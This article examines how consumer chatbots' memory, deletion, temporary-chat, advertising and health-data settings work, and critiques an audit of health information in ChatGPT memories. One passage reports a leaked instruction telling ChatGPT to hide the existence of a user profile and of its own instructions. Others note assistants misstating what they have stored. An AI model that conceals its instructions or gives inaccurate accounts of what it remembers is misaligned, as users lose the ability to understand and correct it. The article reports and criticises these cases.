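Some instructions would prevent the errors described here if models followed them. In its system prompt for Opus 5, Anthropic tells Claude to admit that it doesn't know product details, and neither to confirm nor deny claims about events after May 2026 that it can't check. Under these instructions, if a user mentions the August memory change, the model should look it up or say that it can't tell, rather than insist on the old design.

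xAI went further with Grok. An unofficial copy of its instructions, *Grok 3*, tells the model never to confirm that it has "modified, forgotten, or won't save a memory". If a user wants Grok to forget a chat, the model is supposed to explain how to do it in the settings. This rule makes sense for a product in which the model's "forget" doesn't delete the chat, because it stops Grok from promising something it can't do. The cost is that Grok also can't confirm a change that really happened, so users have to check for themselves.

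The same copy tells Grok to assume that all chats will be saved to memory, but it also states that Grok does not proactively store passwords, financial details or government ID numbers. Someone who has pasted in a password and asks whether Grok will remember it could therefore be told yes or no.

Unofficial copies of system prompts can be outdated or incomplete, and even official ones can be wrong. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, but after Grok posted antisemitic material in 2025, the company blamed prompt text that Willison pointed out was missing from the published history. A published prompt is better evidence of what a company wants people to know about its instructions than of what the model received on a particular day.

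One reported instruction limits when ChatGPT may mention information users have entered about themselves. In a forum thread called *Memory don't work*, a user describes copying a prompt from ChatGPT into Claude and finding extra text attached. The text introduced the user profile, which holds this information, described it as irrelevant to 99% of requests, and told the model to mention it only when a request was directly related. Otherwise, the instruction read, "don't acknowledge the existence of these instructions or the information at all".

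This is a single undated report, and the user thought the text had appeared because of a temporary bug. It concerns the profile, not saved memories, and doesn't show that OpenAI tells ChatGPT to hide its memory today.

### Staying quiet about a memory

An instruction like this has a reasonable purpose. Someone who has told ChatGPT that they teach chemistry doesn't want every recipe to begin "As a chemistry teacher, you'll enjoy this." Most personalization is this minor, and constant announcements would make replies longer and teach people to skip them. An announcement can also reveal private information. If a reply begins "Since you have epilepsy, I've suggested a later start," a coworker reading over the user's shoulder could learn about the user's condition.

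Another, less obvious argument for silence is that a model's explanation of why it wrote something may be wrong. A model told to name the memories behind each reply could often name the wrong ones with confidence.

Users can't correct for an influence they don't know about. Willison tested whether an OpenAI model could work out where he had taken a photo, then realized that ChatGPT could already tell from his earlier chats that he was in Half Moon Bay. He had to rerun the experiment. He noticed the problem because he knows these systems well. A less experienced user might have formed a false idea of what the model could do from a picture alone.

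Participants interviewed by Zhang and colleagues also wanted to know when and why a chatbot used a memory. One called displaying this information "necessary" to reduce the anxiety of dealing with a "black box", and another guessed that the assistant might use all its memories by default. The study didn't test whether participants would still want these notices after seeing them for a month.

An assistant has the strongest reason to mention a memory when the memory changes the substance of an answer. If it leaves out half the restaurants in town because it has stored "User is vegetarian", it should tell the user, since the entry might be old or might describe a guest rather than the user. It doesn't need to mention memories that only lead it to use someone's preferred name or write shorter paragraphs.

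Using a stored fact without mentioning it is also different from denying its use, and the model can still answer truthfully when the user asks. The wording in the forum post doesn't clearly distinguish the two. The model should be free to answer a user who asks "Did you use anything you know about me?", since that question is directly about the profile. But a user who asks only "Why did you suggest this restaurant?" might get an explanation that leaves out the profile, and would have no reason to suspect the omission.

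## What off, forget, temporary and deleted mean

An assistant can be wrong about its own memory, so using the settings is a safer way to remove something than asking the assistant to forget it. But the settings' labels are easy to misread. For each setting, a user needs to know whether the company still keeps the information, whether the assistant can still recall it, and for how long.

### Pause, turn off and reset

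| Control | What the company still keeps | What later chats can recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude: "Pause memory" | Memories and chats | Nothing from memory during the pause; old chats through chat search |
| Claude: "Reset memory" | Chats | Old chats through chat search |
| ChatGPT: Memory off | Past chats | Nothing for personalization, unless the user turns memory on again |
| ChatGPT: "Delete and turn off memory" | Past chats | The same |
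| ChatGPT, some accounts: "Reference chat history" off | Chats and saved memories; details drawn from past chats for up to 30 days | Saved memories |
| Gemini: Keep Activity off | Older chats until they expire or the user deletes them; new chats for 72 hours | Possibly the older chats, through Memory |
| Copilot, earlier app: personalization off | Conversation history, for 18 months | Nothing for personalization |
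| Copilot, new app: saved memories off | Saved memories, until the user deletes them | Nothing from those memories while the switch is off |

When a user switches memory off, Claude offers two options, pause and reset. Anthropic says that chats held during a pause stay out of memory even after the user resumes it, and that a reset is permanent and also covers project memories. Users can delete individual memories only while memory is on, so someone who pauses memory because of one embarrassing entry has to resume it before deleting that entry.

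On work accounts, an owner can turn off Claude's memory for the whole organization. The entries remain stored, but members can't read or delete them until an owner turns memory back on.

Neither option turns off chat search. If a paying user resets Claude's memory on Monday and asks on Tuesday what they said about a divorce, Claude may still answer from the old chat.

OpenAI describes ChatGPT's "Delete and turn off memory" as deleting the remembered information shown in the memory summary. The summary can leave details out, and OpenAI doesn't explain what happens to those. Past chats also stay, so users who want a clean start have to delete them too.

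Gemini has one setting for personalizing replies, Memory, and another for storing chats, Keep Activity, which is on by default for adults. Users can switch off Keep Activity with either "Turn off", which affects only future chats, or "Turn off and delete activity". Both options also disconnect Gemini from Gmail, Google Docs, Maps, Photos, Spotify and YouTube, even if the user only wanted Google to store less.

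### Forget and "Don't mention this again"

OpenAI's "Don't mention this again" is the control users are most likely to mistake for deletion. It appears in the memory summary and reduces ChatGPT's future references to a piece of information, but may not stop them. It doesn't delete the chat, file or email the information came from, so OpenAI still has the information for as long as it keeps that source.

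It is also unclear whether the button stops ChatGPT from using the information or only from mentioning it. OpenAI's instructions present clicking the button and telling ChatGPT not to *use* the information as two ways of doing the same thing. But an assistant could stop mentioning a user's divorce and still take it into account when suggesting holiday plans.

The control is useful for someone whose dog has died, who may not want ChatGPT to suggest dog-friendly hotels but may want to keep the old conversations about the dog. It won't hide a diagnosis from others who share the account, because the original chat remains in the history, where they can open it.

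Telling a chatbot to "forget" something usually removes the memory entry but not the conversation it came from. If a user tells ChatGPT to forget a saved memory, ChatGPT stops using that entry, but the fact remains in past conversations. OpenAI advises deleting both the memory and the chat where the user first shared it. Claude applies a request to forget from the next conversation onward.

Microsoft says Copilot removes an item from its memory when a user types something like "Forget that I like science fiction movies". Microsoft suggests checking this by asking "What do you know about me?", but general questions like this worked badly in the audit by Jarin and colleagues.

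A Meta AI user can type "Forget that I'm a vegan" or delete the detail in the settings, but Meta warns in its instructions that the assistant may still refer to it "if you've recently chatted about it". Meta doesn't define "recently". A user who sees a deleted detail again an hour later might think the deletion failed, when Meta AI was drawing on a recent chat. Meta has a separate procedure for deleting all of a user's prompts.

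### Deleting a memory or deleting a chat

Each assistant connects a memory to the chat behind it in its own way:

| Assistant | If the user deletes only the memory | If the user deletes only the chat |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The chat still mentions the fact | A separate saved memory can remain |
| Claude | The chat remains, and chat search can find it on paid plans | The memories made from it remain |
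| Gemini | The chat remains in the user's activity | Gemini stops using that chat to personalize replies |
| Copilot | The conversation history remains | Copilot no longer uses that conversation to personalize replies |

Suppose someone tells Claude that they are looking for a new job, then deletes the chat in case a colleague sees it. Claude may already have saved the job search in a topic file, and deleting the chat doesn't change that file. The user has to open the list of topics and delete the entry there. Otherwise, on a personal account, the entry can remain indefinitely. Some organizations set a retention period, which also removes memory entries that nobody has updated within that period.

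To stop Gemini from using a chat, Google recommends deleting it. This does not delete instructions the user asked Gemini to save or any public link to the chat, so the user has to delete those separately. Copies that human reviewers have seen can remain for up to three years.

When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, it disappears from the account at once. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company then has up to 30 days to schedule its permanent deletion, unless it needs to keep the chat for security or legal obligations, or has already de-identified it and separated it from the account. The last exception resembles Google's rule for reviewed chats, but OpenAI doesn't give a time limit for it.

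Deleting a ChatGPT conversation also doesn't delete files that ChatGPT has saved to the user's Library, such as an uploaded medical letter. Archiving a chat only hides it, and OpenAI keeps it for as long as any other saved chat.

### Temporary and incognito chats

A temporary chat stays out of the user's history and doesn't add to memory. The company still keeps a copy for a while, and the assistant may be able to read old memories during the chat.

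| Mode | Can it use existing memories? | Can later chats recall it? | How long does the company keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT temporary chat | Only if the user chooses "Personalized" | No, unless the user saves it | Up to 30 days, for safety |
| Claude incognito chat | Unclear | No | At least 30 days on Team and Enterprise plans |
| Claude chat with memory off | No | Yes, through chat search | As an ordinary chat |
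| Gemini temporary chat | Unclear | No | 72 hours |

ChatGPT's temporary chat changed around the start of September 2026. InternetUA's *ChatGPT вас не забув* (2026) reports that OpenAI added a menu with two modes, and that the default ignores existing memories. The other lets the chat use everything ChatGPT already remembers. The user has to choose before sending the first message and can't switch later.

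The new version also lets users save a temporary chat. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, saving turns it into a regular chat, even if it began without personalization. ChatGPT can then use the whole conversation for memory, and OpenAI can use it for training if the user's settings allow. An outside service that receives data from a temporary chat can keep it for longer than 30 days.

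When a user turns memory off for a single Claude chat, Claude adds nothing from it to memory, just as with an incognito chat. But the chat with memory off stays in the history, and Claude can find it later when the user searches from another conversation.

Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats with the user's account for 72 hours. It uses the last 24 hours of the chat as context for replies, and keeps the rest in case of a system failure and to protect users and the public. Google also keeps ordinary chats for 72 hours when Keep Activity is off.

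Sending feedback can greatly extend how long chats are kept. If a user with Keep Activity off reports a bad answer, Google collects the feedback along with context that can include the last 24 hours of chats. It keeps reviewed feedback and the associated conversations for up to three years, disconnected from the account. A complaint about one answer could therefore preserve unrelated conversations from earlier that day.

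### Safety and training when memory is off

Memory settings control personalization. Companies also use conversations for safety and training, under different settings or none.

ChatGPT can carry some information from one chat to another even with memory off. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or intent to harm others. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. For example, a question about medication doses may look ordinary by itself but worrying after a conversation about suicide.

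OpenAI distinguishes these notes from long-term memory because it doesn't use them for general personalization and keeps them only "for a limited time". But information from one chat can still affect replies in another through these notes, so turning memory off doesn't guarantee that every chat starts blank.

The case for the exception is strong. In OpenAI's tests of risk spread across several conversations, the rate of safe responses rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so it is hard to tell how many responses changed. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which suggests that some contained mistakes. The announcement doesn't mention a way for users to read or correct the summaries, and it doesn't specify the time limit.

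Google still uses chats for safety when Keep Activity is off, sometimes with human reviewers. Anthropic may keep content that its safety systems have flagged.

Training has separate settings in some products:

- **ChatGPT:** "Improve the model for everyone" covers both chats and remembered information. A user can leave memory on and turn this off.
- **Gemini:** Keep Activity controls both storage and training, so users can't use it to keep a history of their chats while opting out of training. None of the Gemini settings stops Google from turning chats into anonymized data to improve its services.
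- **Copilot:** Users can opt out of training on text and on voice separately, and still leave personalization on. This applies only to future conversations, and Microsoft may still use them for general product improvement, advertising, security and legal compliance.
- **Meta AI:** Meta uses conversations to improve its AI. It may also share messages with selected partners when Meta AI can't answer a question.

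### Advertising

ChatGPT shows ads to adults on its free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* dates the first tests, in the United States, to February 9, 2026. European users were due to see ads from August 24, according to Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026).

Two switches control how OpenAI selects these ads. Turning off "Past chats and memory" stops OpenAI from using earlier conversations and memories. Turning off "Personalize ads" also stops it from using the user's ad history. Ads still appear with both switches off and can match the current chat, so a user who asks about mattresses can still see a mattress ad.

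Turning ChatGPT's memory off also seems to stop memories from influencing ads. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls* reports that the "Past chats and memory" switch was grayed out on its writer's account, which had memory disabled, but this was only one account.

The default setting for ad personalization seems to vary by place or date. Intelligibberish's *ChatGPT Now Has Ads. Here's What That Actually Means for Your Privacy* (2026), a blog post about the American launch, describes it as on by default. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that OpenAI will ask users to opt in before personalized ads begin.

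According to *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026), the European privacy policy requires consent for ads based on earlier chats. Generic ads don't need consent and can use the current chat, location, time of day and device type. OpenAI's help page states that personalized ads are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, so the consent rule covers ads that OpenAI has not yet launched there.

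OpenAI says it doesn't give advertisers access to chats or memories, and that it doesn't place ads near conversations about health or politics. The second rule covers only where ads appear, so it's unclear whether a sensitive chat can influence an ad next to a later, ordinary one. Temporary chats carry no ads. Free users can remove all ads by accepting fewer messages and losing some tools, such as image generation.

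Microsoft shows personalized ads in Copilot, and users need to change two settings to turn the personalization off completely. Turning off Copilot's personalization setting stops Microsoft from using Copilot conversations to target ads. Microsoft can still use other information about the user until they switch off "See ads that interest you" in their ad settings. Its instructions can seem contradictory because Microsoft states in one note that Copilot's personalization setting does not control whether a user gets personalized ads, and in another tells users to turn that setting off if they don't want ads based on their Copilot history.

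Meta may use conversations with its AI products to personalize ads, depending on the region.

In its privacy pages from October 2026, Google says it doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads and promises to tell users clearly if this changes. It may well change, since Google DeepMind is hiring a director to develop ads for the Gemini app (Horne, 2026, *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*). The job involves building models that combine clues from several messages to detect when someone might want to buy something. After the Bureau of Investigative Journalism asked about the listing, Google replaced "Ads" in the job title with "Monetization" but left the description unchanged.

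Google has not set a launch date for the ads, according to *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026). Dosi also reports the Bureau's finding that chat history would help determine the ads. If so, chats people are having now, under a promise of no advertising, could affect the ads they see later. Google could avoid this by using only chats that begin after it announces the change.

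Anthropic took the opposite position in its own February 2026 advertisement: "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." The slogan is clear, but it gives users less to rely on than a term in a privacy policy.

### The 2025 preservation order

In 2025 a court order overrode OpenAI's normal deletion rules. The New York Times and other plaintiffs suing the company had asked the court to make it preserve user content that might support their case. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the company had to keep consumer ChatGPT conversations from then on, including deleted ones it would normally have erased within 30 days.

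The order covered the ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and developers using OpenAI's API. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or developers with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never stores the content. The court clarified at a hearing on May 27 that Enterprise was exempt.

OpenAI's obligation to keep new conversations ended on September 26, 2025. In an October update, the company said it would keep storing a limited set of user data dating from April to September 2025 because The New York Times was still demanding it. It no longer had to keep any conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

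OpenAI stored the preserved data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access, and only for legal purposes. So a deleted chat could still exist, but ChatGPT was not supposed to be able to recall it. The October update didn't include a date for erasing the remaining data.

This account comes from OpenAI, a party to the lawsuit, which it calls "baseless". It is still useful evidence of what OpenAI kept, because the company was admitting that it could not delete data within its usual period.

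A deletion promise is false if the company has no working process to carry it out or doesn't intend to follow that process. OpenAI says it had such a process and a court order stopped it from using it. Its retention rules also include an exception for legal obligations. The order is therefore not evidence that OpenAI was lying when it made the 30-day deletion promise.

For someone who had deleted a chat in June 2025, a false promise of deletion and a true one overridden by a court had the same immediate result, because the chat still existed. But a company can correct a false promise by changing its software or its wording. When a court overrides a true one, the company has to obey and should warn users promptly. OpenAI published its explanation on June 5, at least nine days after the order took effect. A version of its page on deleting chats also carries a notice that OpenAI may have to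 change retention for "certain services" because of legal developments. The notice links to the explanation but doesn't itself specify the services or dates.

The order can't be the reason ChatGPT recalled personal details after deletion in the 2026 audit. The researchers began testing more than eight months after the obligation ended, and they used invented users whose chats did not exist in 2025.

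## Health information in memory

Most memory controls work the same way for a diagnosis as for a favorite restaurant, but a mistake with the diagnosis can lead to someone losing a job or becoming ill. Health is also a common topic. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

People often mention their health to get one thing done. A student might bring up depression to explain a late essay, or a parent might describe a rash to find out whether it can wait until Monday. Zaman and Hoque connect this to contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting it came from. For example, a patient who expects her doctor to record a miscarriage wouldn't expect a chatbot to mention it in a draft of her holiday newsletter.

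A chatbot can also infer a condition that the user never named. Questions about methadone clinic hours suggest treatment for opioid addiction, and a shopping list with prenatal vitamins suggests a pregnancy. A filter that looks only for disease names would miss both. The inference can be wrong, since the person asking about the clinic may be a nurse or a patient's brother.

A remembered health detail can also prevent harm. Someone might tell a chatbot that they take warfarin, a blood thinner, and months later ask what to take for a sore back. A chatbot that remembers this can warn them against ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin. OpenAI gives milder examples, such as taking a food allergy into account when suggesting a restaurant.

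Users can't rely on this, though. In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT failed to use the relevant fact roughly one time in six, and Gemini told one man that it had stored his medical profile, then retracted the claim. Health details also go out of date. OpenAI warns that a medication may stay listed in someone's connected records after they stop taking it. Anyone with a serious allergy is safer mentioning it again whenever it matters.

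### The four-country audit

The most detailed evidence on health in ChatGPT's memory comes from the September 2026 audit by Zaman and Hoque. It uses conversations donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who exported their full ChatGPT histories in February 2026. They were recruited through Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The researchers excluded anyone who had sent ten or fewer messages, which left 179,057 conversations from 1,057 users. Two-thirds of the users were men, and about three-quarters were under 35.

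The researchers used Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, to analyze the users' side of each conversation. They ran it on their own computers so that the donated chats would not go to another company. The model gave each conversation a risk score from 1 to 5 and, if it found health information, one of seven categories. It then did the same for the saved memories.

Health information appeared in 21.31% of the conversations, and 3.62% scored 4 (high risk) or 5 (extreme risk). A 4 usually meant that the user had named a hospital, clinic or doctor. A 5 was for patient numbers and for conditions that could cause serious social or professional damage, such as HIV or addiction.

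| Kind of health information | Share of health conversations | Share of health memories | Example of a memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex or job given as context | 40% | 62% | A 74-year-old looks after a toddler in a house with steep stairs |
| Diet, exercise and sleep | 25% | 17% | The user follows a ketogenic diet and fasts |
| Symptoms | 16% | 4% | The user has a dry cough and an evening fever |
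| Named doctors and hospitals | 9% | 6% | The user wants a referral to a specialist at a named clinic |
| Stigmatized conditions | 8% | 5% | The user is in treatment for opioid use disorder |
| Patient numbers and similar identifiers | 2% | 2% | A medical record number, with the doctor's name |
| Living conditions | 1% | 3% | The user's electricity has been cut off twice |

Some of the conversation shares are calculated from the paper's separate figures for men and women. The researchers had a language model replace identifying details in the examples before publishing them, so some details are not real. One published memory describes a farmer in rural Saskatchewan, although Canada was not one of the four countries where participants lived.

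### How much of memory is about health

Zaman and Hoque report health disclosures in 2,899 of 7,051 memory records (41.11%). That is nearly twice the rate in the conversations, but the 41% figure is questionable.

The same model gave 82% of the memory records a score of 1, which under the scoring instructions means the text contains no personal health data. Only 1,291 records scored higher, so at least 1,608 records got both a health label and a score of 1. Most of the health labels were for age, sex or job. A note that someone is a 34-year-old engineer, for example, is not obviously a health disclosure.

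The share falls to 18% when only records that scored above 1 are counted, and much of that is diet and exercise. About 5% of records scored 3 or more, the levels meant for symptoms, named clinics, stigmatized conditions and patient numbers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* found a similar share, 7%, of entries containing any of the GDPR's special categories of data, which cover more than health.

The model also scored some records lower than its own labels required. It labeled 203 records as containing an identifier or a stigmatized condition, either of which should score 5, but gave only 96 records that score. The true share of high-risk records could therefore be above the 3.63% in the paper.

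The researchers also seem to have combined all the memories from one conversation into a single "record", which may explain why Garimella counted 12,112 entries for the same number of users. A record that combines several memories is more likely to mention health than a single memory is.

### A cough that becomes a trait

Zaman and Hoque argue that saving a memory can record a passing symptom as a lasting trait. In their example, ChatGPT saved that the "User experiences a persistent dry cough", along with a slight fever in the evenings and some breathlessness when walking. The entry is in the present tense and has no date. If the cough cleared up in a week, ChatGPT could still treat it as current a year later. It might suggest an easier hike because of the cough, or mention it to a user who had forgotten having it.

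The paper doesn't include the message that led to this entry. The user may have asked about a cough that had already lasted for months, in which case "persistent" would be accurate. So the example shows what an undated health entry looks like, but not how often ChatGPT exaggerates a short illness.

The paper's own figures don't support its further claim that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk diagnoses. The high and extreme risk categories made up 3.63% of the memory records and 3.62% of the conversations. Symptoms accounted for 16% of health conversations but 4% of health memories, and stigmatized conditions for 8% and 5%. ChatGPT seems to have favored lasting background facts over passing complaints, as OpenAI intended. But 135 memory records concerned stigmatized conditions, and even a rare entry of this kind can do harm.

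All of these records come from the older list of saved memories. The participants exported their data four months before OpenAI introduced the current version of dreaming, the background process that the paper's opening quotation is about. A process that revises "You're going to Singapore" after the trip might also revise an entry about an old cough. It might instead connect the cough with a medication and a clinic visit mentioned in other chats, which would reveal more than any single entry did.

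### Weaknesses in the audit's method

Using a language model to read 179,057 conversations was reasonable, but its instructions probably inflated the 21.31% figure. The researchers told the model to assume that any symptom, drug or lab result was the user's own unless the user explicitly said otherwise, so a pharmacy student asking about insulin doses for an exam could count as disclosing diabetes.

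Before the analysis, software replaced names, places and phone numbers with generic labels. This lowered the figures further, because the model couldn't recognize some of the hospitals and doctors users had mentioned. It also didn't work on Nigerian languages such as Hausa.

Two researchers checked 200 of the model's judgments and found 94% correct. They saw each label along with the model's written reason for it, which may have made them more likely to agree than if they had labeled the text themselves. The paper states that the only errors were confusions between symptoms and named clinics. A sample of 200 is too small to establish that, and the contradictory memory scores suggest otherwise.

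The paper's comparison of countries also calls for caution. In Brazil, 5.5% of conversations were high or extreme risk, compared with 3.2% in India and Pakistan. The researchers suggest that long waits for public health care lead Brazilians to ask ChatGPT instead, but they didn't ask participants for their reasons. They also describe Pakistani users as unusually reserved because 86.3% of their chats posed no risk, but 86.3% is the figure for memories. The figure for conversations was 81.9%, almost the same as in India and Nigeria.

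### Did users ask for these memories?

More than 95% of the memory records followed no detected request. To find requests, Zaman and Hoque compared the message just before each memory with phrases in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, such as "save to memory" and "lembra disso" ("remember this"). To allow for typing errors, they accepted anything at least 80% similar to a listed phrase. The usual way to calculate this is

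similarity = 1 − (single-letter edits needed ÷ length of the longer phrase)

"Rember this" is two letters short of the 13-character phrase "remember this", so the two are about 85% similar and the misspelled request counts.

The researchers chose a setting of 80% after reading 200 messages. Looser settings wrongly flagged questions such as "do you remember the news?" as requests. But "remember" was on their list of exact keywords, so such questions may have counted anyway, which would overstate the number of requests.

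Like the keyword search in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, this search misses requests that don't use its keywords. The main finding still holds, because the search would have to have missed nearly ten requests for each one it found for even half of the memories to have followed a request.

The 95% figure covers memories on every subject. The paper gives no separate figure for health, but its totals allow a rough minimum. About 327 records followed a detected request. Even if all of them were among the 1,291 records with a health risk score above 1, about three-quarters of those 1,291 would have had no detected request.

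### Rules for sensitive topics

The four largest assistants give users different levels of protection:

| Assistant | Does memory include health by default? | How to keep a health detail out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | No | Leave the sensitive-topics setting off |
| ChatGPT | It can | Use an unpersonalized temporary chat, or turn memory off |
| Gemini | It can, with Memory on | Use a temporary chat, or delete the chat afterwards |
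| Copilot, earlier app | No, according to Microsoft | Avoid typing it in |

Anthropic treats health as a sensitive topic, along with race, religion, politics, gender identity and similar subjects. The first time Claude declines to save something because it is sensitive, a notice in the chat offers to turn on "Include sensitive topics in memory". If the user accepts, another notice appears above the message box each time Claude saves such a detail. Old versions of the mobile app can't show this notice, so Claude doesn't save sensitive details there. By contrast, ChatGPT's "Memory updated" message did not reliably appear with each save in trials by Zaman and Hoque.

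The setting isn't retroactive, so someone who turns it on has to mention an old diagnosis again for Claude to save it. Turning it off removes the sensitive items Claude has saved. In a workplace, the organization can allow the setting, but each member still has to turn it on. Owners can't read members' individual memories.

Even when the user asks, Claude doesn't save certain information to memory, including government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers and immigration status. It is supposed to tell the user when it can't save something for this reason.

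The cautious default can leave out health information that users expect Claude to remember. Anthropic uses a gluten allergy as its example of what Claude will remember once the user opts in, so Claude shouldn't remember one before then. The offer to turn the setting on appears only once. Someone could dismiss it after a chat about religion, mention a penicillin allergy months later, and assume that Claude had saved the allergy because memory was on. The same setting covers allergies and psychiatric diagnoses, although they carry very different risks.

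The switch doesn't affect chat search, so an old chat about epilepsy can still turn up there. Anthropic's help article describes an exception for chats that use linked financial accounts, but none for health chats.

Google relies more on users to keep sensitive information out of memory, because Gemini may draw on sensitive chats whenever Memory is on. Google suggests temporary chats for anything the user doesn't want remembered, but people often don't know in advance that a conversation will turn to their health. A user who asks for a gym plan and mentions a heart condition halfway through has to delete the chat afterwards. Google also warns people not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a human reviewer to see.

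In its privacy FAQ for the earlier Copilot app, Microsoft advises people not to enter sensitive data, including anything that reveals their health status, if they wouldn't want Microsoft to use it for the purposes in its privacy statement. Microsoft also says that Copilot doesn't remember demographic or other sensitive data and never personalizes replies based on health, whatever the user's settings. Both statements can be true, because Microsoft can store a conversation without using it to personalize replies. But Copilot disclosed an invented user's birth date in the audit by Jarin and colleagues, so users can't assume that it filters out all sensitive data.

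ChatGPT's main memory settings have no health switch like Claude's. Since October 2026, users have been able to lock a chat behind a PIN, which hides it from the chat history and from search. This could help someone who shares a tablet with their family. But according to OpenAI, locking a chat doesn't remove what ChatGPT has already remembered from it. A relative could therefore still get a reply that alludes to a locked conversation about infertility.

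### ChatGPT's health service

OpenAI opened a separate health service in January 2026 and removed most of the separation in July. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?* describes the original design, which kept health chats, files and memories in a separate part of ChatGPT. The health section could draw on a user's ordinary chats, but nothing from it was supposed to reach those chats. Even an app already connected to ChatGPT needed new permission to connect to a user's health data, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*.

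Healthcare Innovation's *Will Users Share More Personal Health Data With ChatGPT Health?* quoted a critic who said the separation between health data and other memories had to be "airtight", especially as OpenAI moves toward advertising.

On July 23 OpenAI replaced this separate section with Health in ChatGPT. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI once again makes the case for giving ChatGPT your health records*, reported that it was open to American users aged 18 or older. People can connect hospital records and Apple Health, then ask about them in any chat. OpenAI explained that more than 70% of early users' health conversations had taken place outside the separate section. For example, someone planning dinner might want ChatGPT to consider an allergy without having to open another part of the app first.

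This is a good argument for making health data available in ordinary chats but a weaker one for mixing the memories, because early users who asked a health question in an ordinary chat may not have wanted ChatGPT to bring up the answer later.

OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* says that conversations using the service can create general memories, but that ChatGPT doesn't create memories "directly" from the connected data. Suppose a lab report in someone's records shows a thyroid problem. If they never ask about it, the report shouldn't produce a memory. But if they ask why they are always tired and ChatGPT cites the report, the thyroid problem becomes part of the conversation, and ChatGPT can create a memory from it.

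After a user disconnects their records, OpenAI deletes the connected data within 30 days. Anything ChatGPT has repeated in a chat stays until the user deletes that chat, and they may need to delete a memory too.

Users who want the old separation can create a project with project-only memory, which prevents its chats and ordinary chats from drawing on each other. People who used the January version still have their old chats in a project that works this way. OpenAI recommends a separate project or account for anyone researching a relative's illness, which should also stop ChatGPT from assuming the user has the illness.

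The service also keeps an editable list of the user's conditions, medications and family history. If someone tells ChatGPT that they have stopped taking a drug, it can update the list and show a confirmation in the chat. The list is easier to check than a memory summary that may leave things out, but it doesn't show what ChatGPT has stored elsewhere.

OpenAI has loosened two other protections since July. At first, ChatGPT asked before using connected health data in a reply, unless the user had chosen to always allow it. For connections made since September 14, it uses the data without asking by default, except for sensitive actions such as emailing a training plan to a friend. OpenAI justified the change by saying that more than 70% of Health users had already turned off the repeated requests. Users can still choose "Always ask", but new users now have to find that option in the settings.

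The second change is to OpenAI's July promise not to train its main models on conversations that used connected health data, whatever the user's settings. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on November 19, limits that promise to the connected data itself. OpenAI may now use the conversations to improve its models if the user has the model-improvement setting on, so a lab result that ChatGPT quotes in a reply could end up in training data. Anyone who read the help page in early November, when it still carried the old promise, would now be misinformed.

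The new notice is also narrower on advertising. OpenAI had said it wouldn't use connected health data, or conversations that draw on it, to target ads. The notice repeats that commitment only for the data.

### When US health privacy law applies

American law does not protect all medical information, though many people assume it does. The best-known health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and companies that handle patient data on their behalf. These companies sign a business associate agreement, a contract that sets out how they will protect the data.

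HIPAA usually doesn't cover a consumer chatbot because the chatbot works for the user rather than the hospital. Paubox's *ChatGPT Health launches nationwide but medical records not HIPAA protected* explains that the protection depends on who holds the data. When a patient sends records to ChatGPT, HIPAA still covers the hospital's copy but not OpenAI's.

Paubox also quotes Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, who says that OpenAI is bound only by its own promises and can change its terms at any time. The November change to the training rule supports her point about the terms, but OpenAI is bound by more than its promises, because other laws apply where HIPAA doesn't.

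HIPAA covers a chatbot that a hospital provides under a business associate agreement. OpenAI offers these agreements for ChatGPT for Healthcare, but they don't cover the product's improved memory feature, and OpenAI tells users not to enter protected health information while using it. Anthropic doesn't offer its new memory feature to organizations with HIPAA agreements.

The Federal Trade Commission's Health Breach Notification Rule covers some companies that HIPAA does not. It applies to personal health records, which are electronic records of a person's health information that can draw on several sources and are managed mainly for that person. Health in ChatGPT fits this description well because it combines hospital records with data from a phone. It is less clear whether the rule covers an ordinary chatbot whose only information about a user's migraines is what the user typed in.

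The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule requires a company to notify the FTC and the people affected by a breach. A breach can be a hack or the company's own unauthorized sharing of health information. In its first case under the rule, in 2023, the FTC acted against GoodRx, a drug discount service that had passed users' health information to advertising companies. An assistant that emailed a stored diagnosis to someone the user hadn't approved might also trigger the rule. But the rule doesn't limit what a chatbot may remember or require the company to show users what the chatbot has stored.

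Washington's My Health My Data Act protects people who live in Washington, and others whose health data a company collects there. It covers any information that can be linked to a person and reveals their physical or mental health, including conclusions that software draws from other details. For example, it would cover a chatbot's memory that a user is probably pregnant, inferred from a shopping list.

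OpenAI acknowledges that some information in its health service may fall under this Washington law and a similar one in Nevada. Washington's definition depends on the information, not on where in the app the user typed it, so a diagnosis in an ordinary chat should count too.

| Situation | HIPAA | FTC breach rule | Washington's Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Washington resident types a diagnosis into a personal chatbot account | No | Unclear | Yes |
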